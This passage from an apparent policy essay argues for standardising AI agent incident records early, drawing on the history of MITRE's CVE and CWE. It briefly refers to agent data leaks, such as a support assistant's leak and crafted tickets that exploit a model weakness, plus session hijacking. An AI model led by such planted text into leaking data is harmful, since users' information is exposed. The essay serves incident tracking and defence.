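The main argument for standardising early is that incidents are already happening. If companies record them in incompatible terms, investigators may never be able to compare them, because logs and old model versions disappear. The argument for waiting is that a standard can preserve a mistake. An official category for batched messages, for example, would have remained after the feature was gone. A poor definition would also be hard to replace once it was in contracts and insurance policies.

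Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked NIST for an AI vulnerability database similar to CVE. Before CVE, in the 1990s, security products used different names for the same software flaw, so customers could not easily tell whether two scanners had found one problem or two. MITRE launched CVE in 1999 with 321 entries. It did not need a theory of software security, because people only had to agree that two reports concerned the same flaw.

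MITRE could start numbering software flaws early and fix problems with the format later. The original CVE numbers had room for only 9,999 flaws a year, so MITRE allowed longer ones in 2014 and kept the old numbers valid.

MITRE developed the CWE categories from CVE, which already gave individual cases shared identifiers. Its researchers sorted more than 1,500 CVE examples before publishing CWE in 2006. With agents, publishers have mostly started with the categories instead. They have produced many sets of them, but there is no common way to number an incident such as the support assistant's leak unless it involves a flaw in a product.

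The CVE precedent has limits. A CVE record identifies a product that someone can fix, whereas a leak like the one in the GitHub demonstration may come from a combination of tools that only one company uses. Deciding whether two cases are the same is also harder. Two tickets with different wording might exploit the same weakness in a model, and an update might stop only one of them. CVE also had one organisation in charge from the start, with US government funding, and even that funding nearly lapsed in April 2025.

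The history of CVE and CWE therefore supports standardising incident records before categories. Publishers could agree now on permanent numbers for incidents and on the facts to record with them, such as the MCP version, where the text came from and whose permissions the agent used. They could publish categories as dated drafts and revise them as cases accumulate.

Broad categories are also safer to define early than narrow ones. "Someone gains access to another user's saved state" would have been a valid definition both before and after July 2026. Session hijacking and state handle hijacking could be narrower entries under it, each with its own range of protocol versions. The next protocol change would then require a new narrow entry but leave the broad one unchanged.
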